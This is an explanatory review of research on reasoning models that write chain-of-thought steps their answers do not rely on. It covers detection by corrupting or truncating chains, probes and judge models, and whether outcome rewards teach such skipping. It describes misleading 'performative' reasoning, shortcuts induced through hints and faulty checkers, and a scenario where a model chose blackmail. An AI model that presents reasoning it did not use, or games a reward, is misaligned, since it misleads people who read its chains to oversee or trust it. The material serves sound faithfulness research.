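# When reasoning models skip the steps they write down, and how training affects it

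## What it means to skip a written reasoning step

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out its working, called the chain of thought, at length before it gives a final answer. The chain of thought is sometimes a record of how the model reached its answer, as most readers assume, but the model can also skip a step, which means writing it down as part of the derivation and then giving an answer that does not depend on it. There is strong evidence that models skip steps, but researchers disagree about which kind of training makes skipping more common.

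*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of a chain of thought. Asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, the model writes that it needs the third side, applies the Pythagorean theorem to get 169, takes the square root to get 13, and adds 5, 12 and 13 to get 30. Each line appears to use the line before it. Developers first wanted models to break problems up like this because it often raises accuracy. The working also looks like something a person could check, but skipping puts that benefit in doubt.

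### How a model learns to write its reasoning

Developers use two main methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they collect example texts, here questions with worked solutions, and adjust the model to give a higher probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) in these texts. The model learns to reproduce the reasoning in the examples. If another model, usually a stronger one, wrote the examples, the procedure is called distillation.

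Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) requires questions with known answers, but not worked solutions. The model writes its own solution, and a program checks the result automatically. In the usual version, which *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes, the program extracts the final answer from a marked box and compares it with the reference answer. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. This is called an outcome reward because it depends only on the final answer, not on the steps.

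The check yields one number for a solution that may run to thousands of tokens, and the training algorithm has to turn that number into an adjustment for every token. Many models in this literature are trained with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question, the model writes a group of solutions. The algorithm scores each one, subtracts the group's average score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is called the solution's advantage. Training then makes every token of an above-average solution more likely and every token of a below-average one less likely, within limits that keep the model from changing too much at once.

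Suppose the model writes sixteen solutions and four of them end in the right answer. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in a right solution gets the same 1.73, whether it belongs to the step that solved the problem, a mistaken step, or a step the answer didn't depend on.

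An alternative is to score each step separately, and *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that does so. This approach has proved hard to use at scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists a reward model for individual steps among its failed attempts. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and intermediate steps are hard to check. A model under training also learns to exploit the flaws of any model that grades it.

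### The DeepSeek models

Much of the evidence on skipping comes from the family of models that this last paper describes. DeepSeek made their weights public in January 2025, and researchers have been studying them since. The family includes three kinds of model that were trained quite differently, and confusing them leads to mistakes about which training causes which behavior.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero to reason using only reinforcement learning, without SFT first. It applied GRPO to a base model that had only learned to predict text, sampling sixteen solutions per question. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning between the required tags, but the model could write anything between them. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its reasoning chains grew much longer,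 and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became several times more frequent. The chains were also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-solution.

DeepSeek-R1's training alternated between SFT and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples, then ran reinforcement learning. Next it sampled many solutions from the resulting model, kept only those with correct answers, and used them for a second, much larger round of SFT. A final round of reinforcement learning added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. R1 was therefore not trained on outcome rewards alone. One reward measured the share of words in the chain that belonged to the target language, and the harmlessness reward covered the reasoning as well as the answer. Neither reward tested whether the answer followed from the steps. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic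 Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes SFT followed by reinforcement learning as the dominant recipe for reasoning models since R1.

The R1-Distill models are six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, built on the open Qwen and Llama models. DeepSeek fine-tuned them on the roughly 800,000 examples from R1's second SFT round, about 600,000 of which contain reasoning, with no reinforcement learning stage. This works well for small models. A distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 72.6 percent on AIME 2024, while a Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by large-scale reinforcement learning alone reached 47.0 percent.

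An R1-Distill model has thus learned to imitate text produced by a model trained with reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek did not reward the distilled model's own answers. Its behavior is direct evidence about imitation and only indirect evidence about RLVR. The two are not fully separate even here, because filtering the training text to keep only correct solutions is also a kind of selection by outcome.

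### A worked example

The clearest definition of skipping comes from a deliberately tiny problem. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, study chains with a single intermediate step, in arithmetic modulo 97. In this arithmetic only the remainder after division by 97 counts, so every result lies between 0 and 96, and −1 is the same as 96. One of their chains runs:

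2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The first expression is the question, the second is the written step, and 96 is the answer. If we change the 18 in the written step to 40, leave the question unchanged, and let the model continue, a model that works from the written step computes 40 − 19 and answers 21, while one that works from the question still answers 96.

Wang and colleagues turn this into two definitions. Write e₁ for the question and e₂ for the written step. Let f₂(e₂) be the correct result of the written step taken by itself, and f(e₁) the correct answer to the question. Let g(e₁, e₂) be the answer that the model gives when both are in front of it. Then:

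- Stepwise reasoning: g(e₁, e₂) = f₂(e₂) for every question and every written step. The answer is a function of the written step alone.
- Skip-step reasoning: g(e₁, e₂) = f(e₁) for every question and every written step. The answer is a function of the question alone.

These are two extremes because of the words "for every", and real models fall between them. Even the very small networks that Wang and colleagues train can end up in a mixed mode, where the model gives a confident answer when the question and the written step agree, but spreads its probability almost evenly over all 97 numbers when the two conflict.

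In large models, the mixture appears as behaviour that varies from one problem to the next. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered single steps in correct reasoning chains written by Gemma-2-9B-IT, a nine-billion-parameter model, and had the model continue from the altered text. In 27.8 percent of about 21,000 continuations, it followed the false step to a wrong answer. In nearly all the rest it recovered, sometimes pointing out the error and sometimes not mentioning it. It is therefore more useful to ask how often a model skips, on which problems, and at which steps than to ask whether it skips at all.

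When the written step is right, a correct answer doesn't show whether the model used that step, because f₂(e₂) and f(e₁) are the same number. The stepwise model and the skipping model both print 2 × 9 − 19, then 18 − 19, then 96, so reading more such chains doesn't help. The two models give different answers only when the step disagrees with the question. In the modulo 97 problem, replacing the 18 with any of the other 96 numbers is enough to tell them apart, because each leads to a different answer.

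Training also doesn't distinguish between a model that uses its written step and one that skips it. An outcome reward is 1 for the answer 96 however the model computed it. Wang and colleagues point out that SFT has the same problem even with flawless examples, because a model could fit them perfectly by computing the answer from the question, from the written step, or from a blend of the two. Something besides the training objective must therefore determine which method the model learns, and much of the dispute is over what that is.

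### What skipping is not

Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects how the model actually produced its answer, and skipping is one of several ways to fall short of it. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark of 7,186 problems, divides faithfulness into two testable properties: the output keeps a consistent stance from reasoning to answer, and the reasoning causally influences the answer. Skipping is a failure of causal influence. Four other things look like skipping but are distinct from it.

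The first is openly leaving out a step. A model that goes straight from 2 × 9 − 19 to 96 has skipped a step in the everyday sense, but it has made no false claim about how it got there. Barez and colleagues say that a faithful chain need not put every internal computation into words, but it must get the causally important ones right. A step is skipped in the technical sense only if it is written down and the answer does not use it.

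Carrying a mistake forward, known as error propagation, is close to the opposite of skipping a step. If a model works out 2 × 9 as 40, writes 40 − 19 and answers 21, the answer is wrong, but it shows that the model uses what it writes. Wang and colleagues also discuss a weaker test of faithfulness, which only compares the model's chain with the correct one. That test counts the mistaken chain as unfaithful, even though its last step is stepwise. A published rate of unfaithfulness may therefore include ordinary arithmetic errors.

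Silent correction, where a wrong step is followed by a right answer with no comment in between, points to skipping. Barez and colleagues describe a chain that gives a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 when it should be 13, and a little later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides. The 13 did not come from the written 16. If the chain had included a statement that 16 was wrong and a new calculation of the length, a reader could have followed the correction and there would be no problem.

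Failing to mention a hint is different from skipping a written step. Researchers often put a suggested answer in the prompt and check whether the chain mentions using it. When Anthropic tested cases where the hint had influenced the answer, its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. A chain that leaves out the hint omits a cause of the answer, whereas a chain with a skipped step includes something that was not a cause. A chain can have the first fault without the second. In Barez and colleagues' triangle example, if the prompt includes the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", a model may derive the 13 correctly, then copy the false total without saying where it came from. The chain is unfaithful, but the model may have used the early steps as written. A low score on hint tests is therefore weak evidence of skipping.

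A skipped step is hardest to distinguish from text that the model writes after settling on its answer. In this state, called early commitment, the final answer can be read from the model before the written reasoning reaches it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut chains of thought short at successive points and measured the probability of the model's final answer at each point. On some tasks, this probability barely changed from the first token to the last, and they conclude that the model had in effect fixed its answer before the reasoning began.

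Early commitment and skipping often occur together, but early commitment concerns when the answer becomes available, while skipping concerns which written steps the answer depends on. A model may have the right answer early and still reach a wrong one if someone makes a later line false. It may also skip one step of a long derivation while relying on all the others.

### Why it matters to people who read the reasoning

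Companies and safety researchers read chains of thought to catch things the final answer would not reveal, such as deception or a shortcut that games the task. Others read them to decide whether to trust an answer. Barez and colleagues reviewed 1,000 recent papers that use chains of thought and found that 21.7 percent rely on the chain as an account of the model's internal computation. Of the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did so.

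If a model skips a step, a doctor who checks the line "18 − 19" and finds it correct may have checked something the answer doesn't rest on. If she finds an error and corrects it, the answer may stay the same. The problem is just as serious when a model that skips steps is highly accurate, because its accuracy gives readers a reason to trust written steps that played no part in its answers.

Even stepwise reasoning would not make a chain fully trustworthy. Yu and colleagues distinguish reasoning the model uses from reasoning a reader can verify, and note that an answer may depend heavily on steps too vague to check. Jia and Mu claim only to measure whether the written text constrains the answer, not whether it describes the computation inside the network. Still, if the answer does not depend on a step, a reader who verifies that step learns little about how the model reached the answer.

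The studies conflict on how training affects this. Yu and colleagues trained small Qwen models with RLVR and found that the answer's dependence on the chain fell on 19 of 40 tasks; a little SFT beforehand helped. This suggests that the outcome reward causes the problem and that imitation helps fix it. But Wang and colleagues found skipping in small networks trained only to imitate examples, with no reward, and left RLVR to future work. Anthropic reports that outcome-based reinforcement learning at first made a Claude model markedly more faithful on hint tests, but faithfulness then levelled off at 28 percent on one test and 20 percent on another.

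In Jia and Mu's experiments, whether a false step led to a false answer depended far more on how difficult the task was for the model than on the kind of error they planted. Gemma mostly ignored altered steps in grade-school arithmetic and followed them far more often on hard reasoning problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B followed false steps less often in general. Jia and Mu credit reinforcement learning for this, although DeepSeek gave that model only SFT on R1's output. If the link with difficulty holds generally, a training method could increase skipping by making the model better at the task, because the model would no longer need written steps for some problems.

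## How skipped steps are detected

A correct chain of thought doesn't show whether the model used its steps, so researchers need other evidence. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes by which information from the question can reach the answer. It can pass through the chain or bypass it, and a model may use both routes at once. Researchers look for the bypass in four ways. They read the chain for steps that could not support the answer, cut the chain short, damage a step, or examine the numbers inside the network while it writes. Each method detects something slightly different, so a model can pass one test and fail another.

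### Reading the chain for leaps

The simplest method uses only the written reasoning. If a solution relies on a plainly invalid step but still reaches the right answer, the model probably didn't get the answer from the written argument. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) call this a proof by contradiction, in which they assume that the chain of thought is faithful and look for something that contradicts the assumption.

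They used problems from the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for undergraduates. From a collection of 326 problems they kept the 215 whose answers are hard to guess. They gave these to six models and put the solutions through three stages:

1. They discarded every solution with a wrong answer, because a bad step in a wrong solution is more likely to be an honest mistake.
2. A language model picked out the critical steps, meaning those that the solution, taken at its word, needs in order to reach its answer.
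3. A judge model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking switched on, answered eight yes-or-no questions about a step.

The judge answers eight questions about the step. Three are about its role in the solution: whether it lies on the line of reasoning that leads to the answer, whether another approach later replaces it, and whether the other steps would make a valid argument without it. The judge also decides whether the step makes an obviously invalid deduction, whether it might be a reasonable simplification, and whether it makes the answer easier to reach. The last two questions are whether a later step retracts the claim and whether the model ever acknowledges the bad deduction. If all eight answers fit the pattern of a shortcut, a researcher reads the solution before counting it.

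One problem from the 2024 exam asks for every positive integer n for which positive integers a, b and c satisfy 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without using its thinking mode, gave the correct answer, which is only n = 1. For n = 2, it tried a = 1 and b = 2, got 14 on the left, and found that no whole number c makes 4c² equal to 14. It then wrote that a "careful examination of the constraints" showed there were no solutions for any n ≥ 2, but the solution contains no such examination. One failed trial doesn't rule out other values of a, b and c for n = 2, or any solutions for larger n.

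Arcuschin and colleagues compared a "thinking" and a non-thinking model from each of three developers, using "thinking" to mean trained with RLVR. The table shows how many correct solutions contained at least one shortcut, as identified first by the original judge and human review, and then by a newer judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Model | Type | Original judge and human review | Newer judge |
|---|---|---|---|
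| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Thinking | 5 of 114 (4.4%) | 26 of 114 (22.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Non-thinking | 13 of 69 (18.8%) | 24 of 69 (34.8%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Thinking | 2 of 172 (1.2%) | 17 of 172 (9.9%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Non-thinking | 3 of 81 (3.7%) | 22 of 79 (27.8%) |
| QwQ-32B | Thinking | 1 of 115 (0.9%) | 19 of 115 (16.5%) |
| Qwen 72B | Non-thinking | 10 of 41 (24.4%) | 22 of 51 (43.1%) |

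The original-judge percentages here for the two Qwen models differ from the published ones because Arcuschin and colleagues seem to have swapped the models' totals. They print 2.44 percent for QwQ (1 in 41) and 8.70 percent for Qwen 72B (10 in 115), but they also report that QwQ solved 115 problems and Qwen 72B solved 41.

In every pair, the thinking model took fewer shortcuts. The Claude pair is a single model with thinking switched on or off, so its result reflects how the model was run rather than how it was trained. The rates also depend heavily on the judge. R1's count of shortcuts rose from 2 with the older judge to 17 with the newer one, even though the two judges agreed on 98.3 percent of steps. Both judges pass nearly every step, so they can agree on most steps and still differ widely on the number of shortcuts. Some of the newer judge's extra flags may be false alarms that a human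 reviewer would have removed.

A more basic worry is that a bad inference may still be the one the model made. A student who draws a general conclusion from one case has reasoned badly but hasn't hidden anything. To test whether models could recognize their own bad reasoning, Arcuschin and colleagues showed them their solutions in a fresh conversation. R1 and non-thinking Claude each found a clearly illogical step in every solution with a confirmed shortcut, which suggests that they could. But Claude found such a step in 53 of its 69 solutions, including 40 with no confirmed shortcut, so its result is weak evidence that it had recognized these particular errors.

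The answers might also have come from memory, since old Putnam problems are widely available online. Non-thinking Claude still took shortcuts on problems from the 2024 exam, which appeared after its training data ended. Human review confirmed 14 of the 17 cases that the judge flagged on that exam.

A reader will miss any skipped step that is correct. In the modulo 97 example, every line is true, so a judge finds no error. A reader can see silent corrections, but they seem to be rare. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for them in five non-thinking models' answers to standard mathematics and physics questions, and flagged at most about 2 percent of the correct responses on any benchmark. They attribute these mainly to models having memorized the test questions.

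Comparing a model's reasoning on a question and its reverse can reveal problems that are not visible in either chain alone. When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned from the hemispheres and answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and it answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. Each argument looks passable by itself. Across 4,834 such pairs of questions, Arcuschin and colleagues found systematic contradictions in 0.04 percent of pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking and 13.5 percent for GPT-4o-mini. These contradictions show that something unstated influences the answers, but they do not show which written steps the model skipped.

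### Cutting the chain short

Researchers can also stop a model partway through its chain and make it answer. If it gives the same answer after two sentences as after ten, it did not need the other eight to reach it. This test goes back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which applied it to a 175-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had trained to be a helpful assistant. The model was not a reasoning model in today's sense, and its chains averaged only four sentences. For each question in eight multiple-choice tasks, the researchers sampled 100 chains, cut each chain after every sentence, and asked for the most likely answer at each cut.

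How much the model's answers depended on the chain varied widely by task. The chain changed the answer less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60 percent of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. This dependence had little to do with how much the chain improved accuracy. On LogiQA, a logic test, writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet only AQuA's answers depended more on the chain.

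Lanham and colleagues also tested whether chains help for reasons other than their content. When they replaced the chain with a row of dots, accuracy was no better than with no chain, so extra computing time alone did not explain the benefit. Accuracy stayed almost the same when another model reworded the chain, so the benefit didn't come from information hidden in the phrasing either.

To compare models of different sizes, researchers used a version of the test that takes less compute. They measured how often a model gives the same answer with no chain as with the whole chain. On seven of the eight tasks, the 175-billion-parameter model changed its answer less often than one with 13 billion parameters. They concluded that more capable models tend to reason less faithfully. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) challenges this measure. A model that favors option A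 will often pick A both times, whatever it writes in between, so the paper introduces a version that corrects for such preferences. A model that already knows the answer will also give it both times, so the measure can't show whether a model reasons less faithfully or just knows more.

Later researchers applied the same idea to much longer chains. Some, like Yu and colleagues, track the probability of an answer rather than checking whether it matches. *Drop the Act* (2026) defines a commitment point. Let F(x, y₁…yₜ) be the answer that the model gives to question x when it has to stop after step t, and let a* be the reference answer. The commitment point is then

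c = min { t : F(x, y₁…yₜ) = a* },

the first step after which the model can give the right answer. The definition counts every later step as performative, meaning written for show. For programming problems, the researchers run the code that the model produces at each cut against test cases.

A lucky guess can satisfy this definition. On a question with four options, a model guessing at random is right a quarter of the time, and the minimum is set by the first correct answer even if the model answers differently at the next cut. Forced answers can also underestimate the model, because it may do worse than it could when it is made to answer abruptly, which is an unfamiliar situation.

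Even a perfect measurement would show only when the answer became available to the model. *Drop the Act* calls this temporal faithfulness and separates it from logical faithfulness (whether the steps entail the answer) and causal faithfulness (whether the steps produced the answer). A model that can answer after step 3 of 10 may well have used steps 1 to 3, and may use the rest to check the result.

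### Deleting or corrupting a step

The most direct test of skipping is to change a written step and leave the question unchanged. Lanham and colleagues also used this test. In one of their questions, 30 percent of a fictional population own a TV, and 24 percent of those own at least four. The model correctly worked out that 7.2 percent of the population own at least four. The researchers then changed the 24 percent in the chain to 20 percent and had the model continue from there. It calculated 20 percent of 30 percent and got 6 percent, which was not among the options, so it chose 4.67 percent. The wrong answer is good evidence that the model used the altered step.

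How to interpret the result depends on what the model is allowed to do after the change. Suppose an experimenter changes the written step in the modulo 97 problem to 40 − 19, then asks the question again and shows the model the corrupted chain as earlier work. The model can start over, write 18 − 19 and answer 96. This shows that it can solve the problem, but not whether it would have used its own step.

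The other way is to put the corrupted text in place of the model's own writing and make the model continue from there, which tests whether it uses the step. If the model can write more before answering, it may openly correct the error, as Gemma sometimes did in Jia and Mu's experiments. An experimenter who looks only at the final answer will mistake this correction for skipping. Requiring an answer immediately after the corrupted step prevents this, but it also removes the later steps in which the model might have used the corrupted one.

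Deletion has a related problem, because a chain often states its conclusion several times and a model can copy the answer from a sentence left in. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026), a study of how models choose moves in a two-player game, deals with this by always removing the paragraphs that announce the final decision. Its strongest test also removes everything else the model wrote about the chosen move, including comparisons with other moves.

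#### The True Thinking Score

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents a score for individual steps that allows for redundancy. Zhao and colleagues explain in a blog post that a step can matter in two ways. It may be one of several steps that are all necessary (an "and" step), or one of several that would each be enough (an "or" step), such as a check that confirms an earlier result by another method. Corrupting the check doesn't change the answer while the earlier result remains, so an ordinary corruption test would treat the check as a step the model didn't use.

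They therefore run the test twice for each step. They add small random amounts to the numbers in the step, append the words "The final result is", and read off the probability of y*, the answer that the full chain led to. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. If s is the original step and s′ the altered one, then:

- Necessity: N = P(y* | earlier steps intact, s) − P(y* | earlier steps intact, s′)
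- Sufficiency: S = P(y* | earlier steps altered, s) − P(y* | earlier steps altered, s′)
- True Thinking Score = (|N| + |S|) / 2

Suppose altering a check lowers the probability of the answer from 0.95 to 0.93 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.60 to 0.10 when they are damaged. The check's necessity is 0.02 and its sufficiency is 0.50, so its score, the average of the two, is 0.26.

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60 percent of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35 percent of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30 percent of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Most decorative steps were intermediate calculations, and they were scattered among useful steps rather than collected at the end. To check the score, Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps and asked Nemotron for the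 answer again. Its accuracy stayed mostly the same, but it fell quickly when they removed high-scoring steps instead.

These shares probably overstate how much the models skip. The score uses the answer the model gives immediately after the step. Early in a long problem, the model can't give the final answer yet, whether the step is right or wrong, so both probabilities are close to zero. A step that everything later depends on can therefore look decorative. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps score higher on average, which is what this flaw would produce. They acknowledge that the score is an approximation and may miss some causal pathways.

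Necessity and sufficiency have become common ways to score steps; *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), for example, reports both for 16 frontier models.

### Reading the network's internal state

When a model's weights are public, researchers can also look inside it. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, for every token so far. There are two common ways to read these numbers.

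A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from the model's hidden states, such as its eventual answer. If the probe predicts the answer well from the first few tokens of the chain, the hidden states at those tokens already contain information about the answer. The logit lens, which needs no training, passes the hidden state from a middle layer through the model's last stage, which normally turns the final layer's state into probabilities for the next token. This shows roughly what the model would write if it stopped at that layer.

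In the modulo 97 problem, if the logit lens showed 96 while the model was still writing 18, that would suggest the model had already worked out the answer. The lens detects information only in a form that the model's last stage can read. A probe can find information in other forms, but it may do some of the problem-solving itself.

#### Probes for performative reasoning

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes to look for performative reasoning, in which a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if still working it out. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps of reasoning.

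Boppana and colleagues trained attention probes, which learn to weigh and combine the hidden states of all the tokens so far, because probes that read a single token's hidden state did little better than guessing. At each point in the chain, they compared the probe's prediction with the answer the model gave when forced to answer there. They also compared it with the output of a monitor, another language model that read the text so far and named the option the reasoning had reached, if any.

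They then measured how fast each method's accuracy rose along the chain and took the difference between the probe and the monitor. A difference near zero means that the monitor, reading the text, improved about as fast as the probe. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227. Forced answers gave a similar pattern. On the easier MMLU-Redux questions, both models' answers could be read from their hidden states long before the text revealed them, while on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, R1's text revealed the answer about as fast as its hidden states did.

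On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe was more than 90 percent confident of R1's answer before R1 had written anything. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence didn't change. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux chains, the probe's confidence started at 90 percent or more and never dropped below that. Those chains contained fewer than half as many reconsiderations, sudden realizations and reversals per step as the others. Boppana and colleagues take this as a sign that such moments usually reflect real uncertainty. But they didn't find that written reversals consistently came before or after shifts in the probe's output.

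They also stopped R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95 percent. This preserved 97 percent of R1's performance on MMLU-Redux and saved 68 percent of the tokens, which is strong evidence that R1 rarely needed the rest of the text to answer those questions. The gap between the probe and the monitor is harder to interpret. The monitor was allowed to give no answer, so some of the gap may come from answers it could have given but didn't. The model may also use every step but not write its conclusion until later.

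#### Confidence that rises too early

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, turned early commitment into a detector for shortcuts. It uses the model's output probabilities rather than its hidden layers. At the end of each step, they insert the markers that close the reasoning and open the answer, then look at the probabilities pᵢ of all possible next tokens. Their measure of confidence is the negative entropy,

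C = Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

which is 0 when the model is certain of one token and falls as the probability spreads out. With four equally likely tokens, for example, it is about −1.39. They plot confidence along the chain and use the area under the curve as the score. A high score means that the model was confident from early on.

The researchers tested this on solutions they knew to be shortcuts, which they produced in three ways. They put a hint in the prompt that a Stanford professor favors a certain answer. They trained models with GRPO on mathematics questions whose index number was the answer. They also trained models with a faulty checker that accepted any number divisible by 5. A solution counted as a shortcut if its answer passed only because of the hint or the loophole.

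Zhang and colleagues report the results as AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen shortcut above a randomly chosen faithful solution. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Across three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, the detector reached 0.78 to 0.95 on mathematics and 0.64 to 0.77 on code, where answers are longer and the first token is less informative. TRACE, an older method that samples eight answers at every cut, did about as well on mathematics but took more than ten times as long.

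The detector works well on the cases it was built for, but Zhang and colleagues chose those cases so that early confidence would be suspicious. They kept only challenging mathematics questions, so a small model that was confident in its answer immediately had probably found a hint. On an easy question, a model may be confident early because it knows the answer, as R1 often is on MMLU-Redux.

#### Changing the hidden state

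Changing a hidden state can show whether the model uses the information in it, which reading the state can't. Zhao and colleagues calculated the difference between the average hidden state of steps with high True Thinking Scores and that of steps with low scores. They added this difference to the hidden states of corrupted steps that the model had been ignoring. If the difference controls whether the model uses a step, the model should start to follow the error.

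For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on competition problems, this turned 55 percent of right answers into wrong ones, compared with 4 percent for a random change of the same size. Subtracting the difference from corrupted steps that had misled the model restored the right answer in 56 percent of cases, compared with 27 percent for a random change. The results for other models were less clear. For a Nemotron model on the same problems, subtracting the difference restored the right answer in 54.5 percent of cases, and a random change did so in 45.5 percent. The first result is still some of the best evidence that at least one distilled model is in a different internal state when it uses a written step than when it ignores one.

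### Limits of the tests

Edited text is unnatural, and models may treat it differently from their own writing. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measured this in scenarios where a model could blackmail someone. They inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Sentences they wrote themselves or took from other chains barely changed how often the model chose blackmail. The effects were much larger when they sampled sentences from the model at that point and kept the ones that expressed the intended idea.

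The model ignored about a quarter of the sentences it had not written, but only 11 percent of its own. Models also tended to restate a deleted idea later, so deleting it once was often not enough. Both problems make steps look less important than they are, so corruption and deletion tests may overstate skipping. The main experiments involved decisions rather than calculations, so the size of the bias may be different in mathematics.

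Probes have the opposite weakness, in that they can detect an answer in a hidden state even when that answer has no effect on the model's output. A probe that detects unfaithfulness in one setting may also fail in another. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) had models choose an answer before writing a justification for it, and trained probes to recognize the resulting chains. These probes failed on chains that human annotators had labeled unfaithful. Probes trained on chains in which a hint had changed the answer did better, but only for some models.

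Finally, a step may be redundant without being false. If a model calculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 13 and then checks that 13² is 169, deleting the check will not change the answer, but the check is correct and the model may really have carried it out. Angdembay and colleagues found that redundancy can reverse the results of a deletion test. They compared human labels with a standard score, the average change in the answer's probability when one step is removed. The score's AUROC was 0.349, worse than chance. Among chains with correct answers, those labelled faithful averaged 0.230, while those labelled after-the-fact justifications averaged 0.405. They suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out a missing step again, whereas a justification built around a particular answer is more easily disrupted.

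A language model that read the chains agreed best with the human labels, with an AUROC of 0.782. It did better on correct answers (0.830) than on wrong ones (0.679). The comparison somewhat favors this method because the human labelers also couldn't see inside the network. But the labels alone can't explain the deletion score's failure, because it also ranked chains in the wrong direction when an experiment, rather than a reader, had established that a hint changed the answer.

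## The view that rewarding only the answer teaches skipping

Several research groups attribute skipping to the outcome reward. Two solutions with the same final answer receive the same reward, even if the model used every written step in one and none in the other. Developers accept this because answers are easy to check. The survey *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) explains that an outcome reward needs little annotation and avoids subjective judgments about what counts as a good step.

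### Why an outcome reward leaves the steps free

A little notation makes the argument more exact. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Of Chains and Gains*, a study of models that rate the quality of images, split the probability of an output into two factors. For a question x, a chain c and an answer a,

π(c, a | x) = π(c | x) × π(a | x, c).

The first factor is the probability that the model writes this chain. The second is the probability that it gives this answer once it has both the question and the chain in front of it. Because x appears in both factors, the notation covers both the route through the chain and the route that bypasses it. The reward R(a) is the same for either route. The average reward, which training tries to raise, is

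J = Σ_c π(c | x) Σ_a π(a | x, c) R(a).

If the model has learned to answer directly, π(a | x, c) is the same for every chain. The inner sum is then also the same, so the average reward no longer depends on whether the model writes correct arithmetic, wrong arithmetic or empty phrases before its answer. GRPO still adjusts the chain's tokens, because it gives every token in a solution the same advantage. But over many solutions these adjustments have no consistent direction.

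The argument so far shows only that an outcome reward permits skipping. For the reward to teach skipping, something must also push the model toward the direct route. Mistakes in the written steps can do this. Suppose that in the modulo 97 problem the model writes 40 where it should write 18. If it works from that step, it answers 21 and gets a reward of 0. If it ignores the step, it answers 96 and gets a reward of 1, and GRPO makes that solution more likely. *RFEval* calls the possible result a "reasoning shell", an incoherent chain around an answer that is still rewarded.

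How strongly an outcome reward encourages skipping depends on how accurately the model can answer without its steps. Suppose the model writes the intermediate step correctly 90 percent of the time and always calculates correctly from there, so using the step gives the right answer 90 percent of the time. Skipping the step then gets more reward if the model's direct answers are right 95 percent of the time, but less if they are right only 60 percent of the time. The reward favors the more accurate method, so we should expect models to skip their written steps mainly on tasks they can learn to do without them.

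Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, give a theoretical reason to expect a bias toward shortcuts. They treat reasoning as a complex causal process, and a shortcut as a simple correlation that happens to give the right answers on the training problems. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, tends to find simple solutions. They conclude that rewarding only the answer biases a model toward the shortcut whenever the shortcut works on the training problems. More problems of the same kind may not help, but rewarding individual steps would rule the shortcut out. The shortcuts they describe fail on unfamiliar problems, so the theory applies less clearly to a model that does the right calculation internally but ignores the steps it writes down.

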